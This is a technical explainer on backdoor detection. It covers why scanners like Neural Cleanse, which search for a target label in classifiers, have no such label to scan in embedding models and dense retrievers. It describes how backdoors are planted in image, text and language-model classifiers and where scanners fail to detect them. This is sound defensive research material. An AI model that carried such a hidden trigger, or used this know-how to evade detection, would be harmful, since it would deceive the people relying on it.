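# Why backdoor scanners built for classifiers find no target label in embedding models

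## Embedding models, dense retrieval and backdoors

An embedding model, or encoder, is a neural network that turns an input such as a sentence or an image into an embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers) of fixed length. Developers train encoders to give inputs with related meanings embeddings that lie close together, which lets a computer search documents by meaning as well as by shared words. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Researchers have built scanners that look for backdoors in classifiers, the networks that sort inputs into classes. For example, *Neural Cleanse* by Wang, Yao and colleagues tests each class in turn as the one an attacker may want inputs assigned to. An encoder has no classes, so this test has no obvious counterpart for encoders.

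### Classes and vectors

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) treats an image classifier as a function that takes in an image's pixels and returns a probability for each class. The classifier assigns the image to the class with the highest probability. A network that reads handwritten digits, for example, has ten classes. Whoever trains the network chooses the classes in advance, and anyone who has the finished network can count them because the last layer has one output for each.

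An encoder also returns a vector of numbers, such as the 768-number vectors in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020). None of these numbers represents a class, and an observer can learn little from the whole vector without comparing it with the embedding of another input.

The usual way to compare two embeddings u and v is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

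cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. The denominator is the product of their lengths, so only direction affects the result. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For example, the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), both of length one, have a cosine similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Replacing the second with (−0.8, 0.6) lowers it to 0. Many encoders scale every embedding to length one, which makes the dot product equal to the cosine similarity. Karpukhin and colleagues used the dot product without that scaling and found that other similarity functions performed about as well.

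### Contrastive training

Encoders for search mostly learn from pairs, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Let q be the question, d⁺ the matching document and d₁, d₂ and so on some documents that do not match. Write s⁺ for the cosine similarity between the embeddings of q and d⁺, and sⱼ for the similarity between those of q and dⱼ. *GRACE* (2025), a paper on text embeddings, gives the standard training loss, which goes by the name InfoNCE, in this form:

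L = −log ( e^(s⁺/τ) / ( e^(s⁺/τ) + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/τ) ) )

The fraction is the right document's share of the total score. It lies between 0 and 1, and the loss nears 0 as the fraction nears 1. Training changes the network's weights in small steps that lower the loss. Most steps both raise s⁺, which pulls the question toward its own document, and lower the sⱼ, which pushes the question away from the others.

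The temperature τ is a positive number that divides every similarity before the exponential. Suppose the right document has similarity 0.8 and a single wrong one has 0.6. At τ = 1 the right document gets 55% of the total score. At τ = 0.05, the value in *Embedding-based In-Context Prompt Training for Enhancing LLMs as Text Encoders* (2026), it gets 98%. A low temperature thus turns a small gap in similarity into a large gap in score. It also increases the loss when the wrong document has the higher similarity. If the two similarities are swapped, the loss is about 0.8 at τ = 1 and about 4.0 at τ = 0.05.

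Cosine similarity also needs the temperature because it cannot exceed 1. With 127 wrong documents and τ = 1, the right document would get less than 6% of the score even if its similarity were 1 and every wrong document's were −1. The dot product has no such upper limit, and Karpukhin and colleagues train without a temperature. Whiteley (2026) points out in *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* that the 2018 paper that introduced InfoNCE did the same.

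The wrong documents, or negatives, can come from the batch, the group of examples that the network processes together. With 128 questions in a batch, each question has its own passage as the positive and the other 127 passages as negatives, so no extra passages need encoding. Karpukhin and colleagues add one harder negative per question, a passage that shares many words with the question but lacks the answer. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) notes that a large batch, or one from a narrow subject, will probably contain documents that also answer other questions in the batch, and that the loss pushes those away too.

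There is a theoretical reason to expect this training to produce a good search tool. Whiteley compares two searches over data not seen in training. One ranks items by the encoder's similarities, with randomness controlled by the temperature. The other is an ideal search that follows whatever notion of similarity the training pairs contain. The InfoNCE loss, averaged over the whole data distribution, matches a measure of the mismatch between the two searches, up to an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of negatives. As the temperature goes to zero, the randomised search becomes ordinary search, which returns the most similar item.

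### Dense retrieval

A dense retriever uses one encoder or a pair of encoders to rank documents by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. Karpukhin and colleagues built a standard example, with one encoder for questions and another for passages. They split the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each. The passage encoder turned each passage into a vector ahead of time, and a similarity-search library stored the vectors in an index. When a question arrives, the question encoder turns it into a vector, and the system returns the k passages with the closest vectors, called the top-k. In their setting, k is usually between 20 and 100.

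In symbols, if f is the query encoder and g the document encoder, the score of document d for query x is

s(x, d) = sim(f(x), g(d))

where sim is the dot product or the cosine similarity. Each encoder works on its own input without reference to the other, and for that reason the document side can wait in storage for queries that nobody has yet asked. Comparing a query with every stored vector is slow for large collections, so many systems use approximate nearest-neighbour search, a point that *Efficient Neural Ranking using Forward Indexes and Lightweight Encoders* (2023) makes about dense indexes in general.

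The gain over keyword search is easiest to see when the question and answer share few words. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" and a passage about the actor who played "the villain Sauron". A keyword system has trouble connecting the two, but a dense retriever can place "bad guy" near "villain". On Natural Questions, a test set built from real Google queries, the dense retriever's top 20 passages contained the answer for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25, a classical keyword formula. BM25 did better on another test set, SQuAD, by 68.8% to 63.2%, perhaps because the people who wrote its questions had the passage in front of them and reused its words.

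A retriever's results depend on the collection as much as on the encoder. The same encoder used on a hospital's records and on a software manual produces rankings with no documents in common.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a retriever selects K documents for a question, and a language model writes an answer from the question and those documents (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026, *Backdoor in the Loop*). A fact in the collection but outside the top K reaches the answer only if the language model already learned it in training. In agentic search, a newer arrangement, the language model alternates between reasoning and searching. It writes a query, reads the results, and then searches again or answers. The retrieved passages therefore affect the next query and the decision to stop, as well as the evidence for the answer.

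### Backdoors

Wang and colleagues define a backdoor as a hidden pattern that causes unexpected behaviour "if and only if a specific trigger is added to an input". In their example, a face-recognition system identifies anyone as Bill Gates whenever a certain symbol appears on or near the face. Bill Gates is the target label, the class the backdoor assigns to every input with the trigger, and the person's real identity is the correct label. Without the symbol, the system recognises people correctly. This normal performance on inputs without the trigger is the model's clean behaviour. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) describes the same kind of attack with an accessory as the trigger, where the system identifies anyone wearing it as the person the attacker has chosen.

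The trigger in the face example is universal, meaning that it works on any input, and someone must first tamper with the model to plant it. An adversarial example is a small change that an attacker computes for one particular image, without tampering with the model, and the same change does nothing to other images. Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's intended result. The BadNets attack had a success rate above 99% on handwritten digits.

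Ordinary testing does not find a backdoor because the test data lacks the trigger, which only the attacker knows. Gu and colleagues imagine a user who accepts a model only if its accuracy on held-out data reaches a set threshold, so their attacker aims to pass that check and to control the output when the trigger is present. In their street-sign experiments, a yellow note on a stop sign activated the backdoor, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%.

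### Downloaded checkpoints and what a defender has

Attackers can reach other people's models because few people train their own from scratch. Gu and colleagues observe that training a large network takes a lot of data and weeks of computation, while adapting an existing one to a new task can take a few hours on a single graphics processor. Encoders are especially likely to be reused because contrastive training needs very large datasets, though it needs no hand-made labels. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) gives the resulting cost as the reason ordinary users take encoders that third parties have published online. These users download a checkpoint, the file or files that hold a model's trained weights.

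Hugging Face is the largest public source of models. In its spring 2026 report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 2 million public models and 13 million users, with the 200 most popular models taking 49.6% of all downloads. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* reports that the most downloaded model on 9 July 2026 was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small sentence-embedding model with 255.4 million downloads. Downloads measure how often machines fetch files, and automated pipelines inflate the counts for small models. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how many people use the model, but it does indicate how many systems may depend on a single file.

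Many of the other models on the platform are modified copies. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models and found one IBM language model with 146 recorded descendants over several generations. A backdoor can pass from a model to its descendants. Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored U.S. street-sign network on Swedish signs, and it still lost 25% of its accuracy on average when the trigger was present.

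The family trees can also help a defender, meaning anyone who has downloaded a checkpoint and wants to know whether it is safe. Hugging Face's metadata can include a tag that links a fine-tuned model to its parent, and if the parent is public, the defender can download it and compare the two. This comparison depends on an accurate tag and a clean parent, but documentation on the platform is patchy (about a third of the models in the study had no descriptive page), and the parent may have a backdoor of its own.

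The defender has the weights, so they can run any input through the model and compute how small changes to the input would change the output. They usually also have some clean inputs. For a classifier, Wang and colleagues assume a set of correctly labelled samples. The owner of a retriever is more likely to have ordinary queries and documents, perhaps with a record of which documents answer which queries. Feng and colleagues assume that the defender has little or none of the encoder's original training data and knows nothing about the attack target. The defender also doesn't know the trigger or whether the model has a backdoor.

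The problem remains even when the document collection is trustworthy. Xu and colleagues consider a victim who uses a retriever supplied by the attacker to index their own documents, which the attacker has never touched. The suspect model then produces every vector in the index and the vector of every later query.

If a face-recognition system knows a thousand people, the defender doesn't know which one the attacker chose as the target label, but a scanner can try all thousand. A retriever takes in a query and returns documents in order of similarity, so the defender has no list of labels to try.

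## What the target label does in Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse, the 2019 scanner by Wang and colleagues, uses some clean images to check whether a trained image classifier has a backdoor and, if it finds one, reports the attacker's target label. For each label, it searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier assign images of every kind to that label. It then checks whether one label needed a much smaller change than the rest. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a paper on attacks against image encoders, still uses this method, with up to 300 search steps per class, and ranks the classes by the size of the change.

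### The search for one label

The scanner first needs a general formula for adding a trigger to an image. Wang and colleagues use a pattern Δ, which is a full-size grid of colours, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position. The image with the trigger, x′, is then

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

at every pixel. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, where it is 1 the pattern replaces it, and a value of 0.5 gives an even mix. The size of a trigger is the sum of the mask's entries, written |m| (its L1 norm). Wang and colleagues planted a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in their digit and traffic-sign classifiers, so the mask of that trigger has sixteen 1s and its size is 16. Earlier attacks used only 0s and 1s, but the scanner allows fractions so that it can improve the mask in small steps.

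For a candidate label y, the scanner looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over the clean images x. Here f(x′) is the classifier's output for the changed image, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. The second term is a penalty on size. Without it the search could cover the whole image with a picture of class y, and with nothing but the penalty the best mask would be an empty one. The weight λ sets the balance, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that more than 99% of the images end up in class y.

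Because one mask and one pattern have to work for all the images, the result is a candidate for a universal trigger, not an adversarial example for a single image. It need not match the attacker's trigger exactly. In the digit classifier, the search returned a trigger of size 12 where the original had size 16, and in a classifier of 65 public figures it returned 171 where the original had 576. The gap was wider for two face-recognition models from an earlier attack, the Trojan Attack, which builds its triggers around particular neurons. Their recovered triggers appeared in a different part of the image, and one had size 311 where the original had 3,481. If anything, these differences help detection, because they make the target label's trigger even smaller relative to the others.

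### The inequality behind the scan

Wang and colleagues picture a classifier as dividing the space of inputs into regions, one per label. A backdoor opens a shortcut from every region into the target label's region. Let t be the target label and |T| the size of the attacker's trigger. Let δ(all→i) be the smallest change that makes the classifier assign every input to label i. The claim is

δ(all→t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(all→i) for every other label i

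The trigger already sends every input to the target label t, so the smallest change that does this cannot be larger than the trigger. This follows from the definition of a universal trigger. The claim that other labels need a far larger change instead depends on how trained classifiers behave and on attackers keeping their triggers small to avoid notice. Most later criticism of the method concerns this second claim.

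### The anomaly index

After the searches, the scanner has one trigger size per label and has to decide whether the smallest is suspiciously small. It takes the median of the sizes, then the distance of each size from that median, and then the median of those distances, which is the median absolute deviation or MAD. The anomaly index of a label is

index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution, so an index of 2 means roughly two standard deviations from the median. Wang and colleagues consider any label with an index above 2 to have a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. They flag only outliers with small sizes, since a label that is unusually hard to reach is not suspicious.

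Suppose a classifier has ten labels, and the searches return the sizes in this table. The median size is 99, halfway between 98 and 100, and the median distance from it is 6.

| Label | Trigger size | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 79 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 90 | 9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 93 | 6 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 95 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 98 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 102 | 3 | 0.3 |
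| 8 | 105 | 6 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 107 | 8 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 110 | 11 | 1.2 |

Label 1 scores 79 / (1.4826 × 6), or about 8.9, so the scanner reports it as the target. If the other nine sizes stay the same, the scanner flags label 1 whenever its size is below about 81. Using the median separates label 1 more clearly than the usual test, which measures distance from the mean in standard deviations. Label 1's small trigger pulls the mean down to 92 and raises the standard deviation to 24.7, so label 1 would be only 2.9 standard deviations from the mean.

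In Wang and colleagues' experiments, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and the six matching clean models stayed below 2. The tasks ranged from recognizing ten handwritten digits to recognizing the faces of 2,622 people. The scanner also flagged some non-target labels, one in a Trojan Attack model and 23 in a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels. If trigger sizes were normally distributed, about 2.3% of non-target labels would fall below the cut-off by chance, or 29 of the 1,282 in that model, so 23 false alarms are unsurprising. However, the scanner flagged no labels in the clean version of the same model, which suggests that real trigger sizes don't follow a normal distribution closely.

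### Classifiers with two labels

Suppose a classifier has only two labels, with trigger sizes of 20 and 100, a gap about as large as in the ten-label example. The median is 60 and each size is 40 away from it, so the MAD is also 40. Both labels get an index of 40 / (1.4826 × 40), or about 0.67, and the scanner flags neither.

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, proved that this happens for any two different sizes. The median of two numbers is their midpoint, so both are the same distance from it, and that distance is also the MAD. The distance therefore cancels in the anomaly index, leaving 1/1.4826, and Neural Cleanse passes every two-class model as clean. Such models are common, for example in classifying reviews as positive or negative.

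The test runs with three labels, but on very little data. Sizes of 20, 95 and 100 give the smallest an index of about 10.1. Sizes of 80, 95 and 96 give the smallest the same index, although 80 is not much of an outlier, because in both cases the MAD is the gap between the two larger sizes.

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, attribute the problem to having too few data points. A scanner of this kind has to estimate how trigger sizes are distributed among non-target labels, but a model with K classes gives it only about K sizes. An earlier method by the same group searches every pair of source and target class, which gives about K² sizes, but it also fails with two classes. Their 2022 method tests each class separately against a fixed threshold of one half instead of comparing classes.

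### Five uses of the target label

Neural Cleanse uses target labels to direct its search, list the possible attacks, provide a comparison group, define success and identify the attacked class. It is easy to miss that these functions are separate because a classifier's list of classes covers them all.

The loss in Neural Cleanse contains a candidate label y, and each step of the search raises the probability of that class. Because y is fixed, the search must find one change that moves all images to the same class, as a backdoor of this type does. If the loss only rewarded changing the classifier's answer, the search could settle on a pattern that scatters images over many classes.

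The list of labels includes every target an attacker could choose, so one of the searches must aim at the real one. A scan that finds nothing is therefore some evidence that the model is clean, if the method's other assumptions hold. An encoder has no such list, so *BadEncoder* (2021), a paper on backdoors in image encoders, ran Neural Cleanse on a classifier built from the encoder's output.

A trigger's size means little by itself. The mask of a 28-by-28 digit image can sum to at most 784, while the mask of a 224-by-224 face image can reach 50,176, and classes are easier to confuse in some tasks than in others. The trigger sizes for the model's other labels show what is normal for that model and task, so the defender doesn't need a clean model for comparison. Xiang and colleagues count this among the advantages of the approach.

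A classifier either assigns a changed image to class y or does not, so the scanner can count the successes and adjust λ until more than 99% of the images have moved to y. It needs the same threshold for every label to compare mask sizes fairly, because a small mask that moves 40% of the images to one label isn't comparable to a large mask that moves 99% of them to another.

The scan names the label that the attacker chose. The user learns from it what the backdoor does and which recovered trigger to use in repairing the model. A scanner can name the wrong label even when a backdoor is present. In *We must protect the Transformers*, Raj, Roy and colleagues planted backdoors in several image classifiers and found that Neural Cleanse named the wrong class for two of them, ViT and DeiT, when they were trained on German traffic signs. Both are transformers, networks that split an image into patches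 and relate the patches to one another. The masks for the true target and some other classes were nearly the same size.

### The target label and the correct label

The search loss uses the candidate target label but not each image's correct label. For a photograph of a stop sign and the candidate "speed limit 50", the only class probability in the loss is that of "speed limit 50". The defender uses the correct labels elsewhere in the scan, to identify images from classes other than the candidate.

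The repair step relies on the correct labels. Wang and colleagues take a tenth of the clean training images, add the recovered trigger to a fifth of those, and train the model on the sample for one more pass. A stop sign with the trigger, for example, keeps the label "stop", so the model learns to ignore the trigger. The target label affects this training only through the scan, which used it to find the trigger. Without the correct labels, a defender who knows the target label can find the trigger but cannot repair the model this way.

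### Assumptions and how they fail

Wang and colleagues assume that the defender has correctly labelled clean samples and enough computing power to test and modify the model. The samples need not be the training data, because the scan also separated all the backdoored models from the clean ones when it used only half of each test set. They also assume that most labels are uninfected, reasoning that an attacker who plants many backdoors in one model risks discovery. The basic method further assumes a small trigger that works on any input. The paper also reports experiments that relax these assumptions about the attack.

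When a trigger is large enough, the scanner can no longer distinguish the target label from the others. In the traffic-sign classifier, which takes 32 by 32 pixel images, the index dropped below the threshold once the square grew beyond 14 by 14. The limit depends on how far apart the classes are. The scanner still found triggers that covered 39% of the image in the face model with 1,283 labels, but only up to 18% in the digit model.

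The method needs most labels to be clean because infected labels distort the median and MAD used for comparison. If five of the ten labels in the earlier example had a size of 20 and the rest stayed between 100 and 110, the median would fall to 60, the MAD would be 40, and the infected labels would score 0.67, as in the two-label case. In practice the method failed with a smaller share of infected labels. With 43 traffic signs, the index became unreliable once more than 8 labels had backdoors. The searches still found a smaller trigger for every infected label than for the clean ones, so a person who looked at the recovered triggers could have noticed the infected labels.

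If a trigger works only on images from certain classes, a search that uses images from every class except the target may not find it. For such partial backdoors, Wang and colleagues run a separate search for every pair of source and target labels, then compare the pairs. This version found a partial backdoor in the digit classifier. It relies much more on correct labels, since each search needs images from one source class.

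Other researchers have found that clean labels are not always hard to reach, even when the attack fits the assumptions. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a recovered trigger that almost always sent images to a class that nobody had attacked. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the trigger recovered for "airplane" looked like an airplane. Some classes have features strong enough to sway the classifier without any backdoor.

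The problem gets worse in larger networks. Qiu and colleagues planted a simple trigger covering about 3.5% of the image in four large networks on two datasets. Neural Cleanse judged both the clean and the backdoored version correctly in only one of the eight combinations. In the deeper networks, the recovered triggers looked more like objects of the target class than like the planted patch. On CIFAR-10, Raj and colleagues found an index of 1.71 for the backdoored ViT and 1.31 for the backdoored DeiT, both under the cut-off. The method did better on their convolutional networks, an older design closer to the models it was first tested on.

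### The cost of one search per label

Scan time grows with the number of labels. On one GPU, Wang and colleagues needed an average of 14.6 seconds per label for the face model with 1,283 labels, or 5.2 hours in total. For the larger Trojan Attack models with 2,622 labels, they estimated that the full scan would take up to 17 days, or about nine minutes per label.

Neural Cleanse shortens the scan by stopping all the searches early and ranking the labels by the size of their rough triggers. This works because a search finds a rough answer in its first few steps and spends the rest refining it. In the face model, the scanner stopped the early searches once more than 50 of the top 100 labels had stayed the same from one step to the next for ten steps. It then ran full searches for the 100 most suspicious labels and for 100 others chosen at random, which it needed to estimate the normal spread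 of trigger sizes. The whole scan took 1.3 hours and raised 9 false alarms, compared with 23 for the full version. The anomaly index was almost the same, at 3.92 instead of 3.91.

The shortcut saves 75% of the time, but it still has to start a search for every label and needs a sample of ordinary labels for comparison. Testing every pair of source and target labels would multiply the time by the number of labels again, turning 5.2 hours into about nine months for the face model. Wang and colleagues suggest a divide-and-conquer search that would increase the time only by a factor of the logarithm of the number of labels, but they leave testing it to future work.

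### Target classes in recent defenses for text

Later scanners have changed the search a good deal but kept the target class. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, note that a range of post-training detectors, including Neural Cleanse, solve an optimisation problem for each class and raise an alarm when one class is an outlier. Their method, CSO, addresses the problem of naturally strong classes. An ordinary class gets its score only from its own features, such as the wings of an airplane, while the target class also gets some of its score from the trigger. If the search cannot use a class's own features, the ordinary classes should lose most of their score, and the target class should keep the part that comes from the trigger.

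They show this exactly for a linear classifier, which scores each class by the dot product of the input with a weight vector. The weight vector of an ordinary class is a combination of that class's clean training examples, while that of the target class also contains a part that comes from images with the trigger. When the search may only move at right angles to a class's clean examples, every ordinary class scores exactly zero and the target class scores more than zero. Real networks are not linear, so in practice the method adds a penalty to the loss for resembling the candidate class's clean examples. The defender needs a few labelled examples of every class to compute this penalty.

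Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, adapt the idea to language models that work as classifiers, where the model answers with one of K fixed words. Text is harder to search than images because words can't change by small amounts. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are more than 3 quadrillion possible triggers of three tokens. The method therefore builds its triggers one token at a time, and for each candidate class t it scores a trigger z by

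J(z, t) = M(z, t) + λ · C(z, t)

M is the average probability of the correct answer minus the probability of t, over clean examples from the other classes. A low M means the trigger pushes the model strongly toward t. C measures how far the trigger moves the model's internal state in the direction from those examples to real examples of t. A good candidate has a low total, meaning it changes the answer to t without making the text look like a real member of t.

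The penalty matters because many ordinary words also change the model's answer. Li and colleagues trained a film-review model with a backdoor that used the trigger "Tell me seriously" and the target label "positive". When they ranked single tokens by M alone, "Effective" came first and "seriously" came 830th. With the penalty, "seriously" rose to second place.

To decide whether a model has a backdoor, CSO-LLM compares the classes with one another if there are at least five and applies a fixed threshold if there are fewer. The fixed threshold avoids the failure of Neural Cleanse on two labels. Li and colleagues also use target classes to tune the scanner. They plant backdoors in copies of the suspect model, each with a randomly chosen target class, and keep the settings that recover those classes best. They count a detection only if the scanner identifies the correct target class.

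On language models that sorted questions into seven topics, the token-by-token version found at least 9 of 10 backdoored models in each of four attack settings and wrongly flagged 1 of 10 clean ones. The same search without the penalty identified no backdoored model correctly and flagged all 10 clean ones. The token-by-token version takes about 1,400 minutes on a small two-class model. A version that searches among the model's internal word vectors takes 20 minutes but can't recover the trigger's words. Both versions failed when the trigger resembled the target class, as "fabulous magnificent" does for positive reviews, although a simple filter for out-of-place words removed that trigger from the inputs.

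In *BadLLM-TG*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) assume that the defender has the poisoned training data as well as the model, but they still begin by estimating the target label. They train a model on the data and record how much its confidence in each example varies early in training, because poisoned examples tend to vary more. Their estimate is the most common label among the 5% of examples that vary most. A large language model then proposes changes to texts with other labels and receives feedback on how well each change makes the backdoored model predict the target label. Finally, they train the model on the changed texts with their ground-truth labels, as in the repair step of Neural Cleanse.

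This lowered the average attack success rate from 93.3% to 14.3% across three datasets and four kinds of trigger. Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time to see what each contributed. Without the step that finds the target label, the attack success rate rose from 11% to 95% for a trigger made of biblical writing style, and from 19% to 29% for a rare-word trigger. The rate rose for all four triggers, but by very different amounts.

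Both text defenses depend on a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers. Li and colleagues expect their method to extend to fixed answers of several words, but describe extending it to models that can write any text as a much more ambitious goal for future work.

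## Why a retriever has no list of labels to scan

Neural Cleanse runs one search for each label, so the defender needs a finite list of labels before the scan begins. An encoder instead outputs a point in a continuous space. The documents retrieved for that point depend on an index, which is separate from the model and can change at any time. The model alone therefore gives the defender no list of targets to test.

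### The argument step by step

A scanner needs a complete list of possible targets, because a scan that finds nothing is evidence only about the targets it tried. A classifier comes with such a list, but an encoder's outputs can't be listed this way, since any small movement of a vector gives another possible output. Contrastive training does use something like classes, but they last for a single step. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a pair of encoders that place images and text in the same space. It describes every training step as a classification task with 32,768 classes, each with one example and a caption as its description. Training a text retriever can be described the same way, since each question has to be matched to its own passage among all those in the batch. The next batch brings new classes, and the finished model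 has no output that corresponds to any of them.

Karpukhin and colleagues define a retriever as a function of both a question and a collection of texts, and the downloaded checkpoint doesn't include the collection. Two experiments show how much the collection matters. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) built one index from the Wikipedia of December 2016 and another from that of December 2018, then asked the same system about 82 world leaders who had changed between those dates. With the index from the matching year, it correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the wrong index, it correctly named 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders. *Atlas* (2022) replaced a 2017 index with a 2020 one, also without retraining, and accuracy on questions about 2020 rose to about the level the system had reached for 2017. Both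 experiments measured a language model's answers, which the retrieved documents affect only indirectly, but changing the index still changed accuracy substantially.

The index is usually built after the model, as in the attack that Xu and colleagues consider. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023) argue in *SSL-Cleanse* for catching backdoors in encoders before they spread widely. Anyone who scans a retriever at that stage has no index to work with, and later users may each build a different one.

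### A retriever in the plane

To see the role of the index, suppose an encoder places every input on a circle, so that an embedding is an angle and the cosine similarity of two inputs is the cosine of the angle between them. The index holds four documents, at 0°, 45°, 90° and 200°. One query is embedded at 5° and another at 85°. A backdoor in the encoder moves any query with the trigger to 200°.

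| Query | Document at 0° | Document at 45° | Document at 90° | Document at 200° | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 5°, no trigger | 0.996 | 0.766 | 0.087 | −0.966 | 0°, 45°, 90°, 200° |
| At 85°, no trigger | 0.087 | 0.766 | 0.996 | −0.423 | 90°, 45°, 0°, 200° |
| Either, with trigger | −0.940 | −0.906 | −0.342 | 1.000 | 200°, 90°, 45°, 0° |

The trigger moves the document at 200° from last to first for both queries. This looks like a four-class classifier with a backdoor whose target label is "200°".

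Now the user deletes the document at 200°. Both triggered queries still map to 200°, but they return the document at 90°, the most similar one left. If the user then adds a document at 190°, both queries return that instead, with a similarity of 0.985.

| Index | First result for 5° | First result for 85° | First result for either with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0° | 90° | 200° |
| 200° deleted | 0° | 90° | 90° |
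| 190° then added | 0° | 90° | 190° |

The model and the movement that the trigger causes are the same in all three rows. After the deletion, the query at 85° returns the same first document with or without the trigger, so a defender who tested only that query would see no effect.

The documents divide the circle into sectors, much as a classifier's classes divide its input space. In the original index, any query between 145° and 280° returns the document at 200°, because those angles are halfway between it and its neighbours at 90° and 360°. When the user deletes the document at 200°, the neighbours' sectors expand and meet at 225°. A classifier's weights fix the boundaries between its classes, but a retriever's boundaries move whenever someone edits the collection.

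The similarity score does not give the defender a fixed boundary either. Xu and colleagues describe a ranking by the margin between two documents, which is one document's score minus the other's. They note that adding the same amount to every score cannot change which documents the retriever returns. For example, adding 0.5 to every number in the first table leaves all three rankings unchanged. After the deletion, the document at 90° ranks first with a score of −0.342, although a score of 0.766 ranked only second when the queries had no trigger. A classifier's raw scores also matter only relative to one another, but the competing classes are part of the model.

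In the plane, a defender could test each whole degree as a possible target, which would take 360 searches and no documents. This is impractical in the 768 dimensions of Karpukhin and colleagues' encoders, where the defender would need more than 10^115 candidates to have one within 45° of every direction, a similarity of about 0.71. The embeddings of real text occupy only a small part of that space, so the defender might need far fewer candidates in practice, but would first have to find that part.

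Feng and colleagues likewise conclude that image encoders have no labels for a scanner to iterate over. A defender can still bring in a list from outside the model, such as the classes of another task, a set of class names, the documents in the index, or the two labels "relevant" and "not relevant". But the scan then covers only the targets on that list, so the defender has to guess the attacker's target.

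### Scanning a classifier built on the encoder

The simplest way to get labels is to train a classifier on the encoder's output and run Neural Cleanse on that classifier. The classifier is usually a linear probe, a single layer that learns to turn embeddings into class scores while the encoder stays fixed. The probe has a known list of classes, and it inherits the encoder's backdoor because the encoder maps a triggered image to an embedding that the attacker chose.

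Feng and colleagues tested this on an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, with a backdoor aimed at a photograph of the digit "one" from SVHN, a set of house-number images. They trained three classifiers on the encoder, one for SVHN, one for STL-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles) and one for GTSRB (German traffic signs). Zheng and colleagues ran a similar test with two other attacks, SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, both aimed at the airplane class of CIFAR-10. The table also gives results for a second scanner, ABS, which scores a model by how well its reconstructed trigger works. Neural Cleanse flags a model that scores above 2, and ABS flags one that scores above 0.88.

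| Backdoored encoder | Classifier's task | Neural Cleanse index | ABS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, target "one" | SVHN | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| | STL-10 | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| | GTSRB | 1.49 | 0.36 |
| Zheng and colleagues, SSL-Backdoor, target "airplane" | CIFAR-10 | 2.05 | 0.89 |
| | STL-10 | 1.42 | 0.34 |
| | GTSRB | 1.68 | 0.29 |
| Zheng and colleagues, CTRL, target "airplane" | CIFAR-10 | 1.52 | 0.52 |
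| | STL-10 | 1.28 | 0.44 |
| | GTSRB | 1.16 | 0.37 |

For the first two encoders, both scanners flagged only the classifier whose task came from the same dataset as the attacker's target. Its Neural Cleanse index was barely over the threshold of 2 (as low as 2.05), whereas all six backdoored classifiers in the original Neural Cleanse experiments scored above 3. Each attack was tested on only one encoder, so another run could easily put the index below the threshold.

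The failure on STL-10 for SSL-Backdoor is a little surprising, since STL-10 also has an airplane class. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to the mismatch between the two datasets' labels, which they describe as partly overlapping. For CTRL, neither scanner worked even on CIFAR-10. The CTRL trigger is a faint change spread over the whole image, so a scanner that looks for a small patch is looking for the wrong kind of trigger, even when the target label is on its list.

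In principle, a scan could detect a backdoor even if the classifier lacks the target class. If the backdoor moves all triggered images to nearly the same embedding, any classifier must put that embedding in one of its classes, and that class should be unusually easy to reach. In the toy retriever, a classifier with classes centred on 0°, 45° and 90° would assign every triggered query to the 90° class. A scan might detect this, although it would identify the wrong target. The indices of 1.23 and 1.49 suggest that the effect was too weak to detect in Feng and colleagues' encoder.

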